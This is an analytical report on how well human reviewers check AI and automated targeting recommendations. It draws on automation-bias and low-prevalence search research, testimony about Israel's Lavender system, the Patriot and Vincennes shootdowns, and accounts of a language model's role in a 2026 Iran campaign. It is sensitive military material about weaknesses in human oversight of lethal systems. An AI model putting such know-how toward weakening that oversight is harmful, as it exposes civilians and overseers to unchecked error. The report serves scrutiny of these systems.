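Neither experiment measured how the share of faulty recommendations that reviewers catch changes when they have less time. A test of this would have to give the same reviewers the same faulty recommendations at several speeds. A useful speed to include would be 45 seconds per target, the pace of the officer in the 18th Airborne Corps.

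### Rare mistakes and long lists

Researchers have studied another kind of checking for much longer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had people search artificial X-ray images of luggage for forbidden objects. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that when they cut the share of bags containing such an object from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the share of objects that people missed rose fourfold. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. An officer who checks target proposals is similarly looking for mistakes in the file, and finding none means approving the strike.

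The effect is very large in a phone game that simulates airport screening. Players spotted 92 per cent of illegal items that appeared in more than 1 per cent of bags, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 per cent (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). If those rates applied to targets, a list of 1,000 with 20 mistakes would lead to 1.6 mistaken strikes, and a list with one mistake would lead to 0.73. Better software would still save lives, but cutting its mistakes twentyfold would only roughly halve the number of mistaken strikes. A phone game can't show how many mistakes people checking real targets would miss.

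Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe had expert readers of mammograms look at the same cancers in two settings. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30 per cent of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 per cent when cancers were common.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to explain why people miss rare targets. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they say one is present, but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings hardly changes. The shift in how much evidence they want is about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of psychology. It was no smaller among professionals than among novices,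 and time limits made no reliable difference. The true average is probably below 1.8, because the smaller studies reported larger effects, and more than half of the comparisons that qualified had no usable data.

In the combined results, the shift was much larger when experimenters told people after each image whether they had been right. In some recent experiments, on road hazards and on cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with such feedback. Constant confirmation that nothing was there seems to teach people to expect nothing. Officers who approve targets seldom hear soon afterwards whether the file was correct, so the effect may be weaker for them. But radiologists in a clinic seldom get prompt feedback either, and the mammogram readers still missed two and a half times as many cancers there.

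Other researchers put more weight on attention. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that people's minds wander during a search when they rarely find anything. Some misses may also happen because people press "absent" out of habit, a moment too soon. In one laboratory, people who had a chance to correct their last answer caught many of these mistakes. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

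Checking an identification in a target folder is probably harder than spotting a gun in an X-ray, because a wrong identification may look exactly like a right one, while a screener who notices a gun has little reason to doubt it. Studies of automation also suggest that the reviewer's task is harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The drone and aircraft experiments, in which advice was wrong about half the time, therefore tested people under conditions that should have kept them alert.

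The experiments were also short. Each participant made only 10 or 12 decisions. The officer who could approve 80 targets an hour would make that many in nine minutes or less.

### What officers say about AI

Surveys are a cheaper way than experiments to find out whether officers would trust a targeting system, and people often cite the two as if they measured the same thing. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow surveyed cadets and published the results in 2024. In 2025 Lushenko published a survey experiment within the US military, in which respondents judged imaginary systems with varying features. Kahn and colleagues summarise the picture as trust in AI in theory, combined with a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

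The West Point cadets gave similar answers. They were more excited about AI than the public sample and surer of its benefits, but also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by about seven percentage points, while in the public sample more people agreed than disagreed, by 27 points.

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, yet the two groups' overall trust scores were almost the same, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public. In the combined sample, a person's attitude to AI did not predict whether they would follow a wrong recommendation, so the questionnaire would not have helped anyone select reviewers who check well.

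One reason may be that cadets answering a survey about AI in general have time to think and know what a responsible officer is supposed to say. In the experiment, the same cadets have seconds to decide about one blurred aeroplane. Opinions about a specific machine are more informative. In both drone experiments, people who thought the robot more intelligent deferred to it more often, and in the second, so did people who rated its skill at the task higher relative to their own. A commander who wants to know who will defer to the software could ask officers how well they think they do the job without it, and then test whether they are right.

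### When people use good advice too little

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgment. This could also kill civilians if targeting officers ignored a correct warning that a building was a school.

Kahn and colleagues report aversion, meaning rejection of good advice, in 44 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45 per cent of the public's. These figures don't establish that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the cadet. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and an AI advised them in 44 per cent of rounds, which would give about 519 easy rounds with AI advice, and the analysis has 516. The study counted advice as followed only if the cadet switched answers, so a cadet who was right,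 heard the machine agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected good advice. The researchers also say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

The missile planners provide better evidence. Several refused to use the algorithm because they didn't know how it worked and thought they could do better by hand. According to the experimenters' observations, these planners had the most trouble when the orders changed. Others said afterwards that they should have used the algorithm but had been under too much pressure to think of it. The best plan in the hurried scenario came from a participant who accepted the algorithm's solution as good enough and then improved it by reassigning two missiles. Supporters of decision-support software hope people will use it this way. The approach worked here because the participant could see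 in a few seconds what was worth changing.

In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder published a study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. With accurate computer advice, the pilots did better than pilots without any, and with wrong advice they did worse. Whether a person and a machine together outperform the person alone therefore depends mostly on how often the machine is right. This is a reason to use good software, but not to count on the person as a safeguard when the software is wrong, since that is when the pilots with advice did worse.

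### Countermeasures and their costs

The most commonly proposed remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the machine's advice. Participants in both the drone and aircraft experiments decided first, but many still abandoned correct answers. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so deciding first may still help. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which making people think analytically reduced their overtrust. They suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or giving advice only on request, but they did not test either on decisions to kill.

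Reviewers who decide before seeing the machine's recommendation have to do the work that the software was meant to save them. But whatever the psychological effect of deciding first, storing their first answer lets an inquiry see later whether they had doubts and dropped them.

Forcing people to wait is easier but seems to help less. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to improve the search for rare objects. Slowing people's responses did not help, and neither did having two people search together. If some errors are slips, giving people a brief chance to take back an approval might be a better use of the time.

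Evidence on whether adding a second reviewer helps is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which double reading reduced the effect and another in which it did not, and notes that double reading may be prohibitively expensive. If mistakes are so rare that both reviewers have stopped expecting any, they will tend to miss the same ones, so the second will catch fewer additional mistakes than if their misses were independent.

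Planted errors have the best record, within limits. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. Students found a larger share of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with a known T, each followed by feedback, to a block of 250 ordinary ones. False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent, whereas bursts of frequent targets had increased them in the older experiment. Students took only about a quarter of a second longer to decide that a display had no T.

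The benefit was mostly limited to finding the kind of shape the researchers planted. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, planting mainly Ts helped them find Ts. Eye tracking showed that the students looked more at shapes like the planted ones but didn't search more of the display. If an army planted wrong coordinates in its target folders, its staff would probably get better at noticing wrong coordinates. They might be no better at noticing that a correctly located barracks had become a school, unless the army planted errors of that kind too.

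Planting false cases also has practical drawbacks. In the students' experiment, one display in six was planted. On a real staff, each false folder would take time from a real one, and someone would have to make sure that no aircraft attacked the false target, which is a good reason to do this in exercises. The evidence from breast screening also doesn't support using planted cases in place of a second reader. According to its subtitle, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such cases does not improve sensitivity over double screening.

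Two other ideas are worth testing. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare objects better when the rewards for different objects were unequal. Becker and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people picked the item that looked most like a target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but it came back when other researchers added a second step in which people decided whether the chosen item really was a target. A targeting staff could similarly ask reviewers to pick the five most doubtful targets on a list of 100, then have analysts look for new information on those five. The new information matters because another yes-or-no decision from the same reviewer would probably bring the effect back.

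The cadets' results on training are promising, but they don't come from a trial that compared people who received training with people who didn't. Among the 9,000 adults in the larger survey, the predicted chance of switching an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Switching includes taking good advice, so this isn't a measure of error, but it suggests that a short introductory course could make officers more deferential. The evidence on job experience is mixed. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites work in which inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system, and a study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors.

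### From volunteers to a targeting staff

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble how armed forces identify threats. Participants saw the evidence for less than a second and could not look at it again. A targeting analyst can open the image, zoom in, ask a colleague and read the folder, and a military lawyer may ask questions that neither the analyst nor the colleague had thought of. It would be a mistake to use the 58 or 67 per cent from these experiments in a calculation about Iran.

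Cadets are closer to the people in question, but they are about 20 years old and have not yet commanded anyone. The only experienced planner who stood out in these experiments was an Air Force officer among the 16 missile planners, who was used to designing flight plans with a computer. He trusted the algorithm, thought its plan was good enough and changed little. We can't generalize from one officer, but professional experience can include years of learning that the software is usually right.

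Some findings should transfer better than others. The low-prevalence effect has been found in radiologists and airport screeners, so it probably affects officers too. The effect of skill should also transfer, and it should help officers, because trained analysts make far more correct initial judgments than students do. The exact rate at which people defer to a machine probably won't transfer, because it depends on how uncertain they are, what they believe about the machine and what happens to them if they refuse.

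That last influence is almost absent from laboratory experiments. No participant had a colonel waiting for the list or a pilot already in the air, and nobody's career depended on agreeing. Working in a team can also change how people check recommendations, because members can correct each other's mistakes but can also each assume that someone else has checked. Kahn and colleagues add that a command's procedures might instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The reviewers would then be following orders, so testing their individual judgment would not reveal the problem. The researchers suggest experiments on whole teams to look for this.

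## Testimony and accident inquiries from Gaza and older air-defence systems

Staff may defer to software because their commanders have told them to. Six Israeli intelligence officers said this happened early in the war in Gaza that began with the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The US Army trained its Patriot air-defence missile crews to trust their system before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the crews shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks of the start of the invasion.

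The officers in Gaza were in the loop, while Patriot crews are on the loop when the system is in automatic mode. However, the Patriot accidents fit the "on the loop" label less well than their reputation suggests.

### What six officers said about Lavender

The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed the six officers for +972 Magazine's *Lavender*, published on 3 April 2024. All had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to find targets. Abraham identifies them only by initials.

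Lavender marks people, giving residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be militants, according to Fortune (2024). Another program, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), marks buildings. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* describes a third, Where's Daddy?, which follows the people Lavender has marked and alerts the army when they return home, often to their families.

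The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, including junior ones. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 90 per cent were connected to Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to use the lists and no longer required them to find out why the program had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks and any woman on the list had to be a mistake.

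The other mistakes were harder to spot. They included misidentifying police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

Abraham also found a motive for the speed in a 2021 book written under a pen name by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The commander described people as a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that Gospel produced 100 in a day.

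### What the figures imply

Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which is 26 eight-hour days for one officer or less than three for ten. At half an hour each, 100 analysts would have needed just over three weeks. Trained analysts are scarcer than soldiers, but Israel called up some 300,000 reservists that October, so it could probably have staffed a longer review. One officer told Abraham that junior militants were not worth the time and manpower.

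If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. With a sample of 300 names, the estimate would range from about 2,400 to 5,000.

Checking a target's sex could remove few of these errors. If one in ten of the people wrongly marked was a woman, the officers would catch 370 mistakes and miss 3,330. Even if half were women, 1,850 men would still be wrongly marked. Spending ten minutes on the same check would have caught no more, so limiting it to 20 seconds did less harm than not requiring officers to open the intelligence file.

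The error rate also depends on the score at which the army starts to treat someone as a target. One officer said that when commanders defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program began to flag police and civil defence workers. If a strict cut-off gave 20,000 names with 5 per cent errors and a looser one gave 37,000 with 10 per cent, the 17,000 additional names would contain 2,700 mistakes, or 16 per cent. An army that loosens the cut-off because it has run out of targets is therefore adding names that are wrong much more often than the average for the whole list.

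These figures do not count deaths. Lavender marked far more people than the army could have bombed in those weeks, and officers may have rejected some for reasons unrelated to the program. The 10 per cent figure also leaves out everyone else in the house, so a strike on a correctly identified militant at home with five relatives counts as a success.

### The army's denial and later reporting

On the day the article appeared, the Israeli military said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that its information systems are "merely tools for analysts", as The Washington Times (2024) reported. In a longer statement, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the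 army may attack. It said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's directives, and that the army must weigh the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually. Four days later, military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to gather and analyse information before operations, according to UPI (2024).

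The army's and the officers' accounts are partly compatible. A database that combines phone records, contacts and group memberships can produce a ranked list, and its users may well call it a system that identifies militants. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the accounts, notes that the army does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The accounts conflict mainly over the independent examination of targets. The army's description of what its directives require can't refute the officers' testimony about what they and their colleagues did, although that testimony may cover only some units in the first weeks of the war.

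The army's website had earlier said that Gospel produces a recommendation for an analyst, and that the goal is a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. Analysts would also reach a complete match if they accepted every recommendation without checking it.

Other journalists have since confirmed parts of the account from different sources. In December 2024 *The New York Times*, which had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that the army used up much of its vetted list within days and turned to an unproven AI system to find more targets. This supports what the six officers said about the scale and the haste, but does not confirm the 20-second figure. Two months later the Associated Press quoted Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the reserves, who said that up to 20 people used to spend a day or more reviewing a single air strike.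 He said that with AI the army was approving hundreds a week.

An intelligence officer also told the Associated Press about a spreadsheet that a system had attached to several people's profiles. It was titled "finals" in Arabic and was the only incriminating evidence in the files. The officer opened it and found an exam list with the names of at least 1,000 students. The mistake was obvious from the document, but a reviewer who checked only that the target was male would have missed it.

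Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools, including these three, and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. The fourth used mobile-phone signals to estimate how many people had left an area. According to an analysis from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the army also collected images of Palestinians' faces at checkpoints for a recognition programme, reportedly without their knowledge. In March 2025, +972 Magazine and its partners reported that Unit 8200 was also training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations, so that officers could ask it questions about people under surveillance. An officer could use such a model to check the basis for a Lavender recommendation or to avoid reading the file, but the reporting doesn't establish which happened.

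### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army introduced in 1984 to shoot down aircraft and later adapted to shoot down missiles too. *Patriot Wars* (2017) is a history of the system's automation by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s.

Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, in which the computer helps the crew but a person must authorise each launch, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Engineers had adapted automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would have been hostile. Patriot operates in lower airspace, which it shares with friendly aircraft. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the software was too "brittle"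 for these conditions, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. Crews' first instructions were not to use automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to work through each step, so the crews switched the system to automatic. The Army was very pleased with the system after the war, and Hawley thinks its pride led to complacency. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about what could follow, but he did not persuade the officers responsible for the system and its training. The Army went on to use less experienced crews and give them less training.

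### Two aircraft in eleven days

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply because its transponder had a fault that the airmen did not know about. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

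These details come from the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). It summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board, which named a long list of contributory factors:

- The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was thought to have.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had not practised recognising false alarms.
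- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew were therefore pressed for time in that minute only because they believed the classification. But if the aircraft had really been an anti-radiation missile, waiting might have killed them, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

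After this accident, commanders wanted an extra check before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made them ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile, guided by its own seeker, hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

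US Central Command described the start of this accident somewhat differently. According to a December 2004 newspaper story in the AI Incident Database, the command's investigators found that one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a coordination centre, which designated the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake. As with the embassy in Belgrade, the two batteries' agreement was weak confirmation, because both used the same kind of radar and software.

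The procedure that commanders added after the Tornado was a sensible attempt to put a person back in the loop. It failed because "ready" meant one thing to the director and another to the machine. (If the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode, the same order would have done no harm.)

### What the inquiries blamed and what changed

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, counted the successes as well as the failures. Patriot crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and eight or nine of those engagements succeeded. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and the crews shot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. But the crews carried out only 11 engagements, so 18 per cent of the targets they fired at were friendly aircraft. An operator who sees a missile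 symbol on the screen needs to know the 18 per cent figure, and years of hearing that the system is reliable would lead them to expect an error rate closer to one in 20,000.

The board identified three shortfalls. The identification signals performed very poorly, as they had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Finally, the system operated largely automatically and crews were trained to trust its software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

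Other investigators blamed a narrower cause. Central Command attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to a failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Royal Air Force accepted that the transponder had failed but listed this as one of several causes, most of them American. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army had trained them to do, and the evidence for aborting looked clear only in hindsight.

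Hawley mostly blamed the Army, which he said had trusted the system naively, drilled crews in fixed procedures and failed to recognise that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one. He argued that people are very bad at supervision because they have to stay alert for hours while nothing happens and then understand a complicated situation at once. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Official policy required "positive human control", but nobody had defined this clearly, and in practice it could mean little more than having someone sit at the console. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

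The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the war, immediately made the most drastic change by barring them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That made another accident less likely, but getting permission would often have taken too long to stop a real missile, and Hawley says it was lucky that Iraq had none left to fire. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017. By then the Army had added more checks before firing, accepted that the system can be wrong and taught trainees to question its classifications. But training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they had mastered the job. In tests of new software, crews continued to make similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script.

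Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military fields a system, so its *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes certifying the design before the Pentagon awards a contract. Hawley's history of Patriot supports part of this, since crews inherited an automatic mode with few points at which they could intervene. But the Army first told crews not to use that mode, and later reversed that instruction without needing a new design. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, and conclude that training and doctrine can themselves build in automation bias, and that good practice reduces the risk without removing it.

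### The *Vincennes*, where the data were right

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system at sea. Aegis can fire automatically, but the captain, William Rogers, gave the order to fire.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the timeline from Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airfield that the Iranian air force also used. An operator on the *Vincennes* picked up a military identification code and announced an F-14 fighter. The operator had left the receiver pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew away, so the code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The ship was fighting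 Iranian gunboats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

About seven minutes passed between detection and firing. Rogers had known of a possible threat for three minutes and 40 seconds of that time, and was busy with the gunboats for most of it. In the last half-minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending. The data tapes show that it was climbing steadily and had reached nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles. The officer advising Rogers on air defence could have seen this on the console in front of him, but passed on the report without checking. Rogers's large display could not show altitude in real time.

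Two medical specialists suggested that the petty officer had experienced "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress perceives what they already expect. This has become the usual explanation, but it may be incomplete. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, writes that the computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet that was descending far away. Rogers asked about 4474, and the answer was that it was descending at 450 knots. Fogarty's timeline partly supports this account, since it records that an operator called up track 4474 about two minutes before the missiles were fired and found an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The airliner was flying at about 360. If Cox is right, the sensors were accurate and at least one person reported what the screen displayed, but the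 system had given two aircraft the same track number within minutes.

Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed. Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crowe doubted that Rogers could have ruled out an attack in the time available, even with the correct altitude.

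David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS *Sides*, had heard that the contact was an F-14. But he saw that it was climbing and detected no fighter radar, so he judged that it was an airliner. He didn't pass on his conclusion because he assumed that the crew of the *Vincennes* had better information. On the *Vincennes*, somebody jumped up and called out that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge it. Carlson's judgement shows that the available data were enough for a less hurried person to recognise an airliner, but he was not under attack by gunboats, so it doesn't prove that Rogers could have done the same.

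Nobody received formal punishment. The Navy promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit a second, after an attack by drones and cruise missiles had strained its crew and equipment. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some systemic.

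### In the loop and on it

A person started the attack in three of these four cases.

| Case | Who or what started the attack | Time to decide | Information that could have prevented the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender, as the officers described it | An officer approved the target | About 20 seconds | The intelligence file, which nobody had to open |
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew launched | About 1 minute | The wider air picture and a second identification signal |
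| F/A-18, 2003 | The system fired once its launchers were ready | Not known | Knowledge of the mode that the batteries were in |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The captain gave the order | 3 minutes 40 seconds | The altitude on the consoles and the view from another ship |

Only the F/A-18 shootdown was clearly a failure of on-the-loop supervision. According to the British account, the crew that shot down the Tornado had to act before the missile would launch, so they were giving consent, as the officers in Gaza were. Requiring human approval did not prevent the attacks on the Tornado and the airliner. In both cases, the person who gave approval believed a mistaken classification, and holding fire seemed more dangerous than firing.

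Air-defence crews had a better excuse for deciding quickly, because a real missile or fighter could have killed them within minutes. A junior militant asleep at home posed no such threat to the officer reviewing his name. If the six officers are right, reviewers in Gaza took less time than the air-defence crews, even though they could more easily have taken longer.

The *Vincennes* inquiry shows that witnesses can agree and still misremember. At least six of the crew recalled that the airliner was at 8,000 feet or lower when the missiles fired or struck, but the tapes contradicted them. They had worked in the same room and heard the same reports, and without the tapes their agreement would have looked convincing. The six Israeli officers may also have shared colleagues and complaints, which is a reason for caution about their accounts. But they were describing a routine they had repeated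 for weeks, whereas the crew were recalling a number from a brief crisis. The officers' "about 20 seconds" could easily have been 10 or 40, but they are much less likely to have imagined that they had no duty to read the file.

The larger difficulty is that these officers chose to talk, and those troubled by the work had more reason to do so than those who were satisfied with it or whose unit checked carefully. Six accounts can establish that a practice existed, but not how common it was.

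Official accounts need the same caution. Crowe first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's findings contradicted both claims, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Pentagon's first public version of Fogarty's report left out that the *Vincennes* had entered Iranian waters.

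Inquiries provide records, but governments hold inquiries after disasters. *Meaning-less Human Control*, an academic study of air defence, draws on the *Vincennes*, the Patriot accidents and two airliners shot down over Ukraine and Iran. No board investigated the times when a crew doubted the screen and held fire, so these cases can't show how often crews catch errors. Hawley heard of several near misses in 1991, but only as anecdotes.

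For Gaza, the useful records would be ordinary computer logs of when an officer opened a name, which documents they looked at and when they approved the target. Someone with a random sample of these logs could confirm or refute the reported 20 seconds per name in an afternoon. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army gives access to its systems.

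## What language models did in the Iran campaign, as reported

Outsiders have no computer logs from the American campaign against Iran either, so they rely on official totals, newspaper reports based largely on anonymous sources, some remarks by commanders and suppliers, and a Pentagon official's sworn declaration in a lawsuit about gas turbines. According to all these sources, a language model was part of the targeting software. Their accounts of what it did differ, and they contain little information about the officers who approved the targets.

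### How fast the campaign went

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which began on 28 February 2026. Klare reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Central Command had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the totals are comparable, the rate fell from about 1,000 targets on the first day to an average of 410 a day over the next 11 days and 290 a day over the remaining 26. A staff that had spent months preparing a list would naturally strike the most targets on the first day. The supply of aircraft and munitions also limits the rate, so these figures don't measure how fast any software proposed targets.

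Some published versions of the totals are unreliable. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the count at 13,000 after one month, or about 430 a day, but the White House gave the period as 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, but cites a Reuters story of 20 March, when the total was probably nearer 8,000. Counts of strikes also differ from counts of targets. An Israeli official told the Post that by 11 March Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets. The evidence that Maven supported "almost all" American strikes is weak, though it may well have played some part in nearly every one, since Central Command used it as a common map of the battlefield.

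### Who said what about Claude

In the first days of the war, the Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command was using Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). The Washington Post published the most widely repeated account on 4 March. The News International reprinted its opening in *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), and the link blog skybrian-links carries a longer extract. A week after the Post's account, The New York Times (2026) described a smaller role for Claude in an article about the strike on the school in Minab.

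Two writers with military experience have also described AI's role in the campaign. A former US Navy intelligence officer, now a scholar of military technology, wrote Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, a serving Air Force officer, wrote The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, published in November.

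| Source | Claude's part | How the source could know |
|---|---|---|
| Two people quoted by the Post | With Maven, suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance | Both were familiar with the system, but they are anonymous |
| The New York Times | Does not directly create targets, but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers | Its reporters spoke to people who knew about the school inquiry, but they attribute this sentence to nobody |
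| Shashank Joshi, in Defense One | Helps Maven's other modules and AI models work together, and does not directly recommend targets | He covers defence for *The Economist* |
| Georgia Tech | Helps planners sort information and decide on targets and priorities | The author draws on academic research and earlier naval service |
| The Washington Institute | Adds a "reasoning layer" to Maven | Brennan mostly cites published reports |

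The Post's sources and the Times seem to contradict each other, possibly because the sources were talking about Maven and Claude together and the Times about Claude alone. Maven's image-recognition models mark objects in pictures, and its databases hold sites that analysts recorded years ago. The combined system could therefore suggest a target without Claude having found anything.

"Points of interest" is also a vaguer term than it seems, since it was used in Ukraine for Russian positions. If an officer receives a ranked location with coordinates, the label on the screen makes little difference to the review.

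Suppose a planner asks for coastal missile sites that have been active in the past week. The language model turns the request into a database search, which returns 60 sites with coordinates that analysts entered. Computer-vision detections show that vehicles were recently at 20 of them, and the model lists those 20 in order of importance. It has created no target, as the Times put it, but someone watching could fairly say that Claude had suggested 20 targets and given their coordinates. The model itself would have contributed the search, the order and the wording. Mistakes in these are hard to spot because the planner doesn't see the sites the search missed or the caveat the summary left out.

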